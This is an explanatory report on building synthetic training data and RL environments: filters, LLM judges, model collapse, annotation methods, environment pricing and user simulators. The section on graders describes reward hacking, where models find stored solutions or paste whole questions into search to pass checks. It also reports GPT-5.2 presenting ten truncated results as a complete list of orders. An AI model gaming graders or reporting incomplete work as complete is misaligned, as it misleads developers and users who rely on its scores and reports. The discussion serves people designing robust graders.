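A batch starts with seeds: examples, source documents or written guidelines that show the generating model what to produce. People write the seeds or pick them from existing data, and any fault in a seed can recur in thousands of drafts. *Disciplinary Practices in the Generation of Text Synthetic Data* (Alvarado Garcia, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 52 research articles and found that researchers tend to reuse datasets without considering the datasets' original purpose or biases. Only one of the articles designed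 its data around the needs of a particular group, shoppers with limited English who misspell their searches.

The model then generates drafts. People write its instructions and decide what should vary, such as the topic or the supposed writer, but the drafts often vary much less than intended. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment with preference data, the generator reused a few templates whatever persona the researchers gave it. It also began its posts with remarks about the task, although its instructions forbade this.

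Next, a program removes near-copies, a step called deduplication. Banerjee and colleagues' program looked for overused runs of five words. People have to set the limit, because a loose one leaves repetition in the data and a strict one removes good drafts that share a necessary phrase, such as a standard safety warning. Drafts that express the same idea in different words pass either way. A model that trains on its own test questions gets a misleadingly high score, so the researchers also compared the drafts with their test questions and found no overlap.

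People also write programs to check whatever can be checked automatically, but a draft can pass every check and still be false or useless. For example, Banerjee and colleagues filtered drafts to match the lengths of human examples. This cut the average conversation from 227 tokens to 180 but didn't show that the remaining advice was good.

An LLM judge then assesses what programs can't. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), a project on German law, a model compared each question and answer with the statute behind it and cut 31,777 candidates to 23,905. People write the judge's criteria, and they also need to measure its mistakes, because even a strict judge can miss many bad items. In *DKL* (2026), a judge that kept only question-and-answer pairs it rated 10 out of 10 discarded 26% of the questions about one book and 32% of those about another, but it caught only about 71%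 of the pairs that people identified as badly formed.

Experts then review a sample of what remains. In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), two people reviewed 50 examples from each dataset, and each accepted at least 88% of the items that an LLM filter had kept. Samples this small give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer accepts 44 of 50 items, the true share of good items could be from about 76% to 95%. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also found no consistent standard for human evaluation, so a seller's claim that people checked a dataset means little without the sample size, the criteria and the error rate.

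Before release, the developer decides whether the error rate in the sample is acceptable for the intended use. If it isn't, someone has to find the stage that caused the errors. This is much easier if every item has a record of its seed, its prompt and the model that wrote it. The developer can also use these records to withdraw everything that came from a faulty source.

### Forty million preference pairs at Skywork

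*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger pipeline. To train reward models, which score responses as people would, the model developer Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and kept 26 million. Because the pairs already existed, the pipeline only had to select and relabel them.

People took part in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs over eight rounds:

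1. People verify preference labels under a written protocol. They must use a search engine for factual claims and have a model run any code. They may consult other models, but the final decision is theirs. The results are called gold labels.
2. LLMs label other pairs, which produces silver labels. A reward model trains on the silver labels, and the gold labels test it.
3. For every gold pair the reward model gets wrong, the pipeline fetches up to eight similar pairs from the unverified pool. If the reward model gives the correct choice a probability p above 0.5, the limit is 8(1 − p), rounded up. A probability of 0.6 therefore brings in up to four pairs, and 0.9 brings in one.
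4. Several LLMs label the fetched pairs after reading similar pairs with gold labels. Each model votes repeatedly, and the pipeline combines the votes.

This method uses human labels sparingly, to find the reward model's weaknesses and to give the LLMs examples. The LLMs' labels serve as the training data.

The second stage involved no people. The pipeline kept a pair without relabelling it if the best reward model from the first stage assigned high confidence to the existing label. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified data, also helped select pairs. One of the finished models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 across seven tests. The best earlier open model in the comparison, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8.

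The method produced useful training data, but about 25 million of the 26 million pairs went through the second stage, where a wrong label could survive if the reward model made the same mistake as the original labeler. A developer who copies this design therefore needs to audit a random sample of the cases where the reward model is confident.

### How many errors survive a filter

The share of errors left after a check depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of drafts that are wrong, φ the share of good drafts the check accepts and ψ the share of wrong drafts it accepts. Then:

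share wrong after the check = pψ / (pψ + (1 − p)φ)

Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts and 200 are wrong. A check removes 90% of the wrong drafts and 5% of the good ones, leaving 20 wrong and 760 good. About 2.6% of the remaining drafts are wrong.

This result assumes that the check catches every kind of error equally well. If the generator and the judge come from the same model family, they may share misconceptions. Suppose half of the wrong drafts come from a shared misconception, and the judge catches only 10% of those but still 90% of the others. Five times as many wrong drafts then pass the check as would if it caught 90% of them all.

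| Check applied to 1,000 drafts | Wrong drafts left | Good drafts left | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One judge that catches 90% of errors | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| One judge that catches 71%, as in *DKL* | 58 | 760 | 7.1% |
| One judge that shares half of the generator's errors | 100 | 760 | 11.6% |
| Two judges that each catch 90%, with unrelated mistakes | 2 | 722 | 0.3% |
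| Two judges that both share half of the generator's errors | 82 | 722 | 10.2% |

A second judge is therefore very valuable if its mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's and almost worthless if they are the same.

In *PADMÉ*, Chang, Mao and Qi (2026) measured a case close to the bad end of this range. They had AI agents serve simulated customers in pairs of conversations and told the agents to do better in one than in the other, for example by being friendlier. These instructions determined each pair's label. Two LLM judges, one after the other, then discarded pairs in which they preferred the conversation that was meant to be worse. After 1,673 attempts, 1,000 pairs remained, at about two cents each.

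Six people also judged 150 unfiltered pairs, with three people on each pair. The label matched the human majority on 73.3% of the pairs before filtering, 84.2% of those left after the first judge and 84.6% of those left after the second. The first judge removed 22 of the 40 pairs whose labels conflicted with the human majority, along with 14 of the 110 whose labels matched it. The second removed only 2 of the remaining 18 conflicting pairs, along with 8 matching ones.

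One possible reason is that the second judge, gpt-oss-120b, had also written the instructions that were supposed to make the conversations differ. The sample is too small to tell, and it covers only first attempts. Of the 1,000 finished pairs, 230 came from retries of cases that had already failed, and errors are probably more common among those.

Asking the same judge repeatedly and taking the majority vote reduces random mistakes but makes systematic ones more consistent. If a judge has a 70% chance of being right on an item and its votes are independent, the majority of nine votes is right about 90% of the time. If it has only a 30% chance, the majority is right about 10% of the time.

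*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model's own confidence can be a poor guide to its best answers, so finding them can take an outside check. The researchers trained a model to compute eigenvalues, numbers that describe a matrix, and had it produce 50 candidate answers per problem. For 60.4% of problems, at least one candidate was within 1% of the right answer. The candidate the model rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2% of problems.

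### Model collapse and the case for keeping old data

Surviving errors can do more damage if the developer uses the trained model to generate the next batch. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this loop in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it write a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. When later models were trained without any of the original text, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round of training, performance fell only slightly.

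Model collapse starts with the loss of rare material, a stage Shumailov and colleagues call early model collapse. If a phrase appears once in 2,000 sentences, a sample of 1,000 sentences has about a 61% chance of missing it. In the simplest mathematical model, anything missing from one generation's sample can never return. Limits in what a model can represent and flaws in the training procedure can add to these sampling errors. In late collapse, the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

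In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues objected that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They trained successive generations of small language models on children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous data, the models got worse. When they added the output to the original stories and all earlier output, performance stayed the same or improved.

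Their analysis of linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, explains the difference. With replacement, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, each new dataset is a smaller share of the training data, and generation i adds at most 1/i² as much error. If the error that replacement adds per generation is one unit, the total with accumulation is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 units. After ten generations, the total is 10 units with replacement and at most about 1.55 with accumulation.

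More data alone does not give this protection. If the developer discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic set each time, generation i adds 1/i units of error, so the total is about 2.9 after ten generations and keeps growing. The guarantee only limits the error and does not ensure any improvement. With one type of image model, accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

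Researchers still disagree about how dangerous model collapse is. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) holds that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that recovery is then nearly impossible. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) ties collapse to unstable sources. In its analysis, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if the model that generated the data learned only from stable sources. *Position* (2025), a paper on the competing definitions of collapse, notes that in a simple setting, total collapse takes more generations when the dataset is larger. By that measure, total collapse is hardly a present threat, although rare material can disappear much sooner.

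For a developer producing a single batch, losing rare cases is the more realistic concern. Keeping the human data is an easy safeguard, and comparing how often unusual topics or dialects appear before and after generation can reveal the loss early.

### Checking as a remedy for collapse

Keeping old data limits the damage, but a good check can also add information the generator lacks. Feng and colleagues derived the point at which filtered data stops being useful:

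p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

In their model, training succeeds completely if the generator's error rate p is below a threshold p* and fails completely if it is above. The threshold is the error rate at which wrong labels begin to outnumber right ones in the accepted data. For the 90% check described earlier, ψ is 0.10 and φ is 0.95, so p* is about 0.90.

The theorem tolerates 90% errors, but it assumes unlimited data, a task with two possible labels, acceptance decisions that are independent of each other, and acceptance rates that stay the same throughout. A judge that often misses errors on one subject violates the last assumption, and most of the labels it accepts on that subject could be wrong even if it performs very well on average.

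Feng and colleagues also tested several checks on news summaries. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on an eighth of a dataset and had it summarise all the training articles. A model trained on the eighth of these summaries that best matched human-written ones outperformed a model trained on the complete human-written set. That check needs a human summary of every article, so a developer short of human data can't use it. Llama 3 wrote better summaries than Llama 2, but using it to select summaries worked about as well as selecting them at random. A model that writes better summaries doesn't necessarily select them better, so a developer should measure φ and ψ on a calibration set before choosing a model for selection.

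Over repeated rounds, an imperfect check also gradually passes its own mistakes on to the model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that in linear regression the model's estimate converges on the checker's estimate. Suppose the true value is 10, the checker's estimate is 11 and the model starts at 8. If each round halves the model's distance from 11, its estimates are 9.5, 10.25 and 10.63. The error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds and then climbs towards 1. A developer who stopped testing after the second round would think the method was working well.

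The proof requires a growing supply of checked data and a checker whose range of acceptable beliefs includes the truth. Experiments with images of handwritten digits fit the prediction. The generator started with 500 real images and retrained for 40 rounds on the best tenth of its output. With a strong checker, its images scored 21.17 on a measure where lower is better, close to the 17.56 of a model trained on 60,000 real images. Without a checker, the generator's images deteriorated badly. But the strong checker had trained on those same 60,000 images, so it was passing on information from real data.

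Even a perfect checker can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyses a checker that knows exactly how far each answer is from the truth. A tighter limit on that distance leaves fewer examples, and these may be mostly ones the model already handles well. When training updated only some of the model's parameters, a common way to save computing, tightening the limit first reduced the model's error and then increased it. Moderate randomness in generation also helped. These results again come from linear regression, but they give good reason to train on data filtered at several limits and compare the results before choosing the strictest one.

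### Correcting drafts and anchoring

All of these checks need some trusted human judgement. Asking experts to correct the model's drafts can save money, but it risks anchoring, in which experts stay too close to the model's answer.

Raters in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tended to adopt the suggestions they were given. Yi (2026) notes in *Double Triangle Annotation* that these suggestions also made the raters more confident but no faster. A developer could therefore pay for the same number of hours and get labels that are less independent.

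The developer can measure the problem by hiding the model's answer on a random share of items and comparing how often experts give the same answer as the model with and without seeing it. If they agree with the model on 92% of the drafts they see but 80% of similar items they label blind, the suggestions are probably influencing about 12% of their decisions. Some of that influence may be useful, as when the model's answer corrects an expert's mistake, so someone also has to establish which answers are right.

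### Double Triangle Annotation

Yi's method asks people to settle disagreements between models instead of correcting a single draft. Yi applied it to French medical directories printed between 1887 and 1906, which list doctors' names, diploma years, addresses and consultation hours. It has four steps:

1. Two models from different companies read the same page. If they agree on a field, such as an address, the system accepts it.
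2. If they disagree, a person looks at the page and both readings and decides.
3. Another pair of models and another person repeat the process independently.
4. A final reviewer settles any field on which the two results differ.

The method depends on the models making different mistakes. If two models have error rates of 8.7% and 4.4% and their errors are independent, both are wrong on at most 0.4% of fields, and they give the same wrong answer even less often. But Yi's rates are based on errors per word, and a field can contain several words, so the limit for whole fields could be higher.

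Yi tested the method on one page with 380 fields, which two people had also transcribed without help from models.

| Stage | Word error rate before | Word error rate after | Fields corrected by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Qwen, with the first person | 8.7% and 4.4% | 3.0% | 70 |
| Llama and Grok, with the second person | 6.9% and 14.1% | 0.8% | 100 |
| Final reviewer | 3.0% and 0.8% | 0.3% | 16 |

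The second layer was useful partly because people make mistakes too. The first person accidentally left a whole entry blank.

Two errors remained, and both involved unclear print. In one, Claude and Qwen misread the name "Taibout" in the same way, so the system accepted their answer. Llama made the same mistake and Grok made a different one, and the person deciding between them chose Llama's. Yi argues that showing people two conflicting answers reduces anchoring, but here both answers were wrong. The print may have been too poor for anyone to read correctly.

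On a larger set of 13,595 fields, the two people reviewed 1,601 and 1,857 fields, and the final reviewer corrected 991. That is about one human decision for every three fields. However, Yi had first removed 150 of the 210 columns of text, including those on which the models often disagreed. This raised the agreement rate from 75–80% to 86–88%, so harder pages would need more human work. People also checked 60 fields on which the models had agreed and found no errors, but a sample of 60 can't rule out an error rate of nearly 5%. The second person was also the final reviewer, which weakens the final review.

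The approach suits transcription because each field has a short answer that a program can compare. It is harder to apply to medical explanations because two good ones can use different words, so a developer would first need a reliable way to tell whether they agree.

### Expert feedback that revises the codebook

Settling a disagreement fixes only one item, but adding the expert's reasoning to the codebook can improve the labels on thousands of others. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to do this in a project that sorts tutors' remarks into 30 categories, such as types of teaching strategy.

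Six models from different companies labelled 6,595 remarks using an early codebook. The researchers then measured disagreement on each remark:

D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here p is the share of models that chose a given label, the sum covers all the labels chosen, and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if they choose six different labels. An even split between two labels gives 0.39.

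Two education experts then used the difficult cases in three ways. They edited codebook revisions that a model had drafted, answered a model's questions about how to apply the rules, and labelled 120 difficult remarks while explaining their reasons. For the second and third methods, a model then revised the codebook using what the experts had written. Six models then applied each version to 4,032 remarks that the experts had labelled separately.

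| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy of the models' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | No extra time | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | No extra time | 53.1% |
| Experts edited a model's revisions | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled cases and gave reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own revision over six months | See below | 57.8% |

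Editing the model's text barely helped. The model drafted its revisions without any information about which side of a disputed boundary the experts would choose, so its proposals were guesses. Labelling worked much better, especially for the ten categories with the most disagreement, where the models' F1 score rose from 0.30 to 0.57. The experts labelled without seeing the models' predictions, so they also avoided anchoring on them.

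A new team shouldn't expect three hours of exercises to replace the six months spent on the codebook. Each expert estimated having spent about 300 hours on the wider project, including labelling and discussion, before the exercises began. They may have been able to explain difficult cases so efficiently because they had already spent months arguing about them. The comparison is also limited because the experts did the editing first and the labelling last, and the exercises covered different categories.

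The test also measured how well models followed each codebook, and a model had written the winning version, so people might find the experts' own version clearer. Models' accuracy is the relevant measure for a developer who plans to label in bulk with models. But the result comes from only two experts and one project, so it needs a small trial on the developer's own task. The trial could consist of a few hours of blind labelling on the cases where models disagree, followed by a test of the old and new codebooks on remarks the experts labelled separately.

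## Simulated environments and simulated users

Training on finished examples shows a model what good work looks like. In an RL environment, the model attempts the work itself and learns from its scores, which suits jobs with many steps, such as processing a refund.

### How a model learns in an environment

An environment has a workspace, such as a folder of code or a copy of a website, and tools for acting in it, such as a search function. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI, describe a copy of Excel in which a model must turn raw data into a pivot table of revenue by region. The grader compares the result with a reference solution. One such copy can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has only one task.

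Surge AI's Corecraft simulates customer support at a fictional shop for computer parts. It has 23 tools and more than 2,500 customers, orders, products and other entries. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, describe how they used 1,000 of its tasks to train GLM 4.6, a model with 357 billion parameters:

1. The model attempts a task 16 times, each time in its own copy of the shop.
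2. An LLM judge compares each final response with a rubric that experts wrote for the task. The reward is the share of criteria the response meets.
3. The training program compares the 16 rewards and adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely.
4. The updated model moves on to further tasks.

The comparison in step 3 uses a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). In its standard form, each attempt gets an advantage:

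A = (R − R̄) / σ

Here R is the attempt's reward, and R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that task. Suppose a grader gives 1 for success and 0 for failure, and 4 of 16 attempts succeed. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

Tasks therefore have to be hard but possible. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing a success, but a group of 16 has only a 28% chance.

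One pass through Corecraft's 1,000 training tasks produces 16,000 attempts. At ten minutes each, a person would need about 2,700 hours to grade them, so the automatic grader replaces a lot of human rating. But people still have to build the shop, write the tasks and rubrics, and look for ways to fool the grader before the model finds them. When the model never succeeds at a task, a person may also have to solve it without help to show it is possible.

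### Prices and quality control

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly agreed on prices, which vary widely with the type of work. The price of a basic website copy comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Basic copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
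| Contract with a supplier | Often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

Spread over 300 tasks, a $300,000 copy adds $1,000 to the cost of each task, and a $20,000 copy adds about $67. A developer can also save a lot by accepting tasks that its competitors may buy too.

The first environments were mostly for mathematics and coding. Interviewees now see strong growth in environments for office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, and for longer tasks that span several programs. Some interviewees sell environments, so their growth forecasts deserve caution. But the large data providers Mercor, Surge and Handshake, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too.

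The main bottleneck is maintaining quality as production grows. One founder said that finding experts "isn't that hard" but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher worried about contractors who secretly use language models to write tasks. Another complained that many suppliers use AI to write copies of websites, and that the copies are too buggy to be useful.

### Mechanize's case for expensive tasks

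In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that developers should pay more for each task because the computing spent on it is too expensive to waste. Their company, Mechanize, builds environments and would benefit if developers agreed.

They expected a typical attempt to reach 500,000 tokens within a year. With 64 attempts per task and a price of $15 per million tokens, one training run would cost:

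500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

If the developer uses the task in five runs, computing costs $2,400 in total. Erdil and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to spend that much on computing and only $100 on the task. They predicted that developers would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task and turn away from cheap, automatically generated ones.

Computing for five runs costs $2,400, which brings the total to $2,500 for a $100 task and $4,400 for a $2,000 task. The $2,000 task is better value if the model learns at least 1.76 times as much from it. With only two runs, computing costs $960 and the totals are $1,060 and $2,960, so the model has to learn 2.8 times as much from the more expensive task.

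Erdil later gave a lower figure for the number of runs. In Mechanize's recorded discussion *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, he said that developers usually use a training task "maybe a couple of times" because models need variety. His colleague Stephen Yang said that developers buy cheaper environments in large numbers for training and pay more per task for evaluation, where noisy results waste researchers' time. This is close to the opposite of the 2025 prediction for training, though it supports spending more on evaluation.

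The arithmetic also assumes that cheap tasks teach less. Only training experiments can show whether they do, and by how much.

### What cheap environments have achieved

In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 generate 1,000 environments, starting from the names of 100 popular websites. For each environment, the model wrote ten tasks, a database, tools, and code to help check the results. A program ran the main components and sent any errors back to the model to fix. This cost about $57 per 100 environments, or roughly six cents per task.

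The researchers trained three small Qwen3 models on about half of these environments and tested them on outside benchmarks. The model with 8 billion parameters improved on all three:

| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 (using software functions) | 53.8 | 65.9 |
| τ²-bench (serving simulated customers) | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| MCP-Universe (using real online services) | 6.7 | 11.2 |

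On BFCLv3, the gain was 26.7 points on simple tasks but only 1.1 on hard ones. Training the smallest model on ten environments made it much worse, while training it on 100 gave large gains and training it on 526 gave even larger ones.

Two LLM judges reviewed a sample of 100 environments. They found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, and judged that bugs made 14.0% and 11.5% of tasks impossible. At Mechanize's $2,400 per task, wasting 14% of the computing would cost $336 per task, which is near the low end of the price of a hand-built task. Some waste may therefore be acceptable, as long as the model doesn't also learn bad habits from the faulty tasks.

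Environments can be even cheaper if no model writes them. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules to invent people, articles about them and questions such as "Who is the friend of Alice's parent?" A model had to search the articles for the answer. The researchers trained four small models on about 55,000 of these questions, and other copies of the models on the same number of real questions, most of them answerable from Wikipedia.

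The real questions worked better on tests that used the same 2018 version of Wikipedia. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 56.7 after training on the real questions and 52.2 after training on the fictional ones. On tests from newer versions of Wikipedia, the advantage of real questions shrank for all four models and disappeared for the two Qwen models. Kabra and colleagues' explanation is that a model can answer some real questions from memory, but it has to learn to search in a fictional world. *ReSyn* (2026) also reports relative gains of 14% and 27% on two benchmarks from automatically generated reasoning problems paired with code that checks the answers.

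Corecraft is the best evidence here for expert-built environments. Training in it raised GLM 4.6's pass rate on 150 unseen Corecraft tasks from 25.4% to 36.8%, about 17 more tasks. The model's scores on three outside benchmarks also rose by 4.5 to 7.4 points. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which sells such environments. They did not train the same model on cheap ones for comparison, so their results show that expert-built tasks can work but not whether they are worth the extra money.

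At Barber and Denain's prices, 1,000 expert tasks would cost $200,000 to $2 million, while Wang and colleagues' entire set cost about $570. The two projects used very different models, so their gains are not directly comparable. A fair test would train the same model on each kind of task, with equal total spending on tasks and computing. Until someone runs that test, a developer could use generated environments for basic tool use and pay experts for difficult tasks, where Wang and colleagues' environments helped least.

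### Graders that reward something other than the task

A model can sometimes reward hack, which means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by finding a stored solution instead of working one out. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. One founder said a grader needs many rounds of testing before it is robust.

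Even a grader that checks the answer correctly can reward a bad method. Kabra and colleagues made some questions harder by adding details, such as a person's hobby. Some details were so rare that a model could paste the whole question into the search box and find the right article immediately. The model therefore stopped breaking questions into steps and did worse on real questions.

Random grading errors are less dangerous than consistent ones. If a grader gives the wrong verdict at random 20% of the time, good attempts pass 80% of the time and bad ones 20%, so good attempts still get more reward on average. But if one trick always gets bad attempts passed, training makes that trick more common.

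Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested the effect of random grading errors on coding tasks. Error rates of up to 20% lowered the final score by no more than about one point, and 30% lowered it by about two. They caution that an overall error rate doesn't capture everything that matters about a grader. In medicine, law and finance, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, estimate that inexpensive LLM judges cut grading costs by about 99%, while models trained with them scored 1 to 3 points below those trained with the best judge.

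Both papers come partly from Handshake AI, which sells training data. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the broader claim that data quality is secondary. It argues that supposedly wrong data in earlier experiments contained correct examples, which made training on noise look more effective than it was.

τ-bench, a widely used customer-service benchmark, shows how far an automatic grader can depart from users' opinions. An AI agent helps customers of an airline or a shop while following company policy, and a program checks whether the final database matches the expected result. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play the customers and then say whether the agent had succeeded. They said it had in 70.6% of the conversations that the program failed. In 33% of those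 it passed, they said the agent had failed or only partly succeeded.

The program may be right in some of these cases. Customers can't see the database, so they may leave satisfied after the agent has changed the wrong order, or call a correct refusal a failure. But the program can also reject a valid solution that its designers didn't expect. To find out which problem is more common, the developer can have someone review a sample of the disagreements using both the conversations and the records.

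Combining two kinds of grader also helps. Wang and colleagues gave an LLM judge the record of each attempt and a program's report of what had changed in the database. With this grader, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 65.9 on BFCLv3, compared with 60.0 when only the program graded and 55.5 when only the LLM judge did.

### What simulated workplaces leave out

Even a good grader can't test for difficulties that are missing from the simulated environment. Wang and colleagues left logins, conversations with customers and requests that the agent should refuse out of theirs. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 76.4 to 70.8 on BFCLv3's hallucination tests, where the right response is sometimes not to use a tool. The other two models' scores hardly changed. The researchers think their reward system was a likely cause of the drop, because it always encouraged tool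 use and penalised refusals.

Corecraft deliberately includes some flaws found in real company data, such as conflicting dates and incomplete records. Its search tool returns at most ten results and doesn't indicate when there are more. Asked for all of November's orders of a product, GPT-5.2 received exactly ten, the earliest from November 18, and reported them as the complete list. A simulation that returned every order would not have revealed this weakness.

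Unexpected user behaviour is even harder to include. Erdil gives the example of a user who accidentally pastes a huge document into a password box and freezes the website. Mechanize gave models 24 hours to write a program that imitates a Game Boy Advance, an old handheld games console. The models could compare their work with a perfect reference version, but most only tested whether a game would start, and none played a game. Their programs typically started games well but broke down during play.

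Before paying for hundreds of tasks, a developer can ask a few people who do the job to list recent cases that went wrong and check how many of them could happen in the simulation.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Agents that deal with customers also need someone to talk to. A user simulator is a language model that plays the customer from written instructions. Developers can use it to run thousands of conversations without recruiting anyone, but the results may not hold for real people.

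Zhou and colleagues replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 adults in the United States, recruited through Prolific. The agent was always GPT-5.2. Three separate groups each covered the same 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. Then 31 language models played the same customers.

The agent succeeded on 63.6% of tasks when the users were people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. The simulators were more polite and gave more information up front. Of the messages people wrote, 29% had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. One person took eight turns to return an air purifier because they gave details only when the agent asked, while GPT-4o finished the same task in three.

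The researchers combined their measurements into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. It averages six scores: four for behaviour, one for how closely the agent's success rates match, and one for how closely ratings of the agent match. Each behaviour score is an average of comparisons of this form:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the simulator's figure and H is the figure for people. GPT-4o's similarity for very short messages is 100 × 2 × 1 / (1 + 29), or about 7. Its similarity for politeness, which appeared in 49.0% of its messages and 15.3% of people's, is about 48.

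The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while groups of people compared with each other averaged 92.7. More capable models were not always more realistic, as GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, slightly below the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. Changing the instructions did not easily close the gap either. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually and show frustration, its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

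People playing a part may also make mistakes that they wouldn't make with their own orders, so 63.6% could be too low for real customers. It could also be too high, because Zhou and colleagues used an LLM judge to remove poor-quality conversations. In a check of 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered good. If it tended to reject conversations with confused or unusual customers, the remaining ones were too easy for the agent.

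### Differences between simulators, countries and dialects

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o as the agent on the retail half of τ-bench. They first changed only the model simulating the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of 115 tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who updated the simulator could therefore record a gain of nearly nine percentage points without changing the agent.

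They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in nearly every group. Each person completed four of 18 tasks. The researchers had chosen three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, according to how often the agent succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. They measured the simulator's error as:

calibration error = Σ w × |success with people − success with simulator|

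The sum covers the six difficulty levels, and w is each level's share of the human conversations. In the United States, the error was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with the first group and 39.4% with the second. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap in success rates was nearly 19 percentage points.

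The study recruited only people aged 18 to 34 in the other countries, so the fairest comparison is within that age group:

| Participants aged 18–34 | Calibration error | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |

The differences in success between countries were not statistically significant. With about 160 conversations per group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is roughly 11 points, so the study could easily have missed a real gap. The dialect gap in the United States was significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. But all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black and all the Standard American English speakers were White, so dialect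 may not be the whole explanation.

An accurate average can hide large errors on individual tasks. Across the 18 tasks, the agent's success rate was 50.0% with the simulator, close to the 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English, but the simulator underestimated success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. With US participants as a whole, the agent's success rate was 30.8% on the tasks it had never completed with the simulator, and only 39.0% on those it had completed 60% of the time.

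Some of this error probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so more runs with the same simulator would produce some successes at the "0%" level. The sorting can't explain the dialect gap, because both groups faced the same tasks.

Changing the simulator's instructions reduced the calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. Asking the simulator to be less polite reduced the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and 6.2 for Indian participants, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulator a local name and city reduced the error for India by 7.9 points and increased it for Kenya by 8.6.

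Simulators can also lead developers to fix the wrong problems. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with the simulator. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people, but only 40.0% of those with the simulator. A developer who studies only simulated failures may work on the agent's technical mistakes and overlook how it handles misunderstandings.

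### Training and testing need different simulators

In evaluation, a simulator should reproduce the mix of people who will use the agent. If 29% of real messages are very short, about 29% of simulated ones should be too, or the success rate won't apply to real customers. An unrealistic simulator may still rank agents correctly if it inflates all their scores equally, but neither study tested this with people and several agents.

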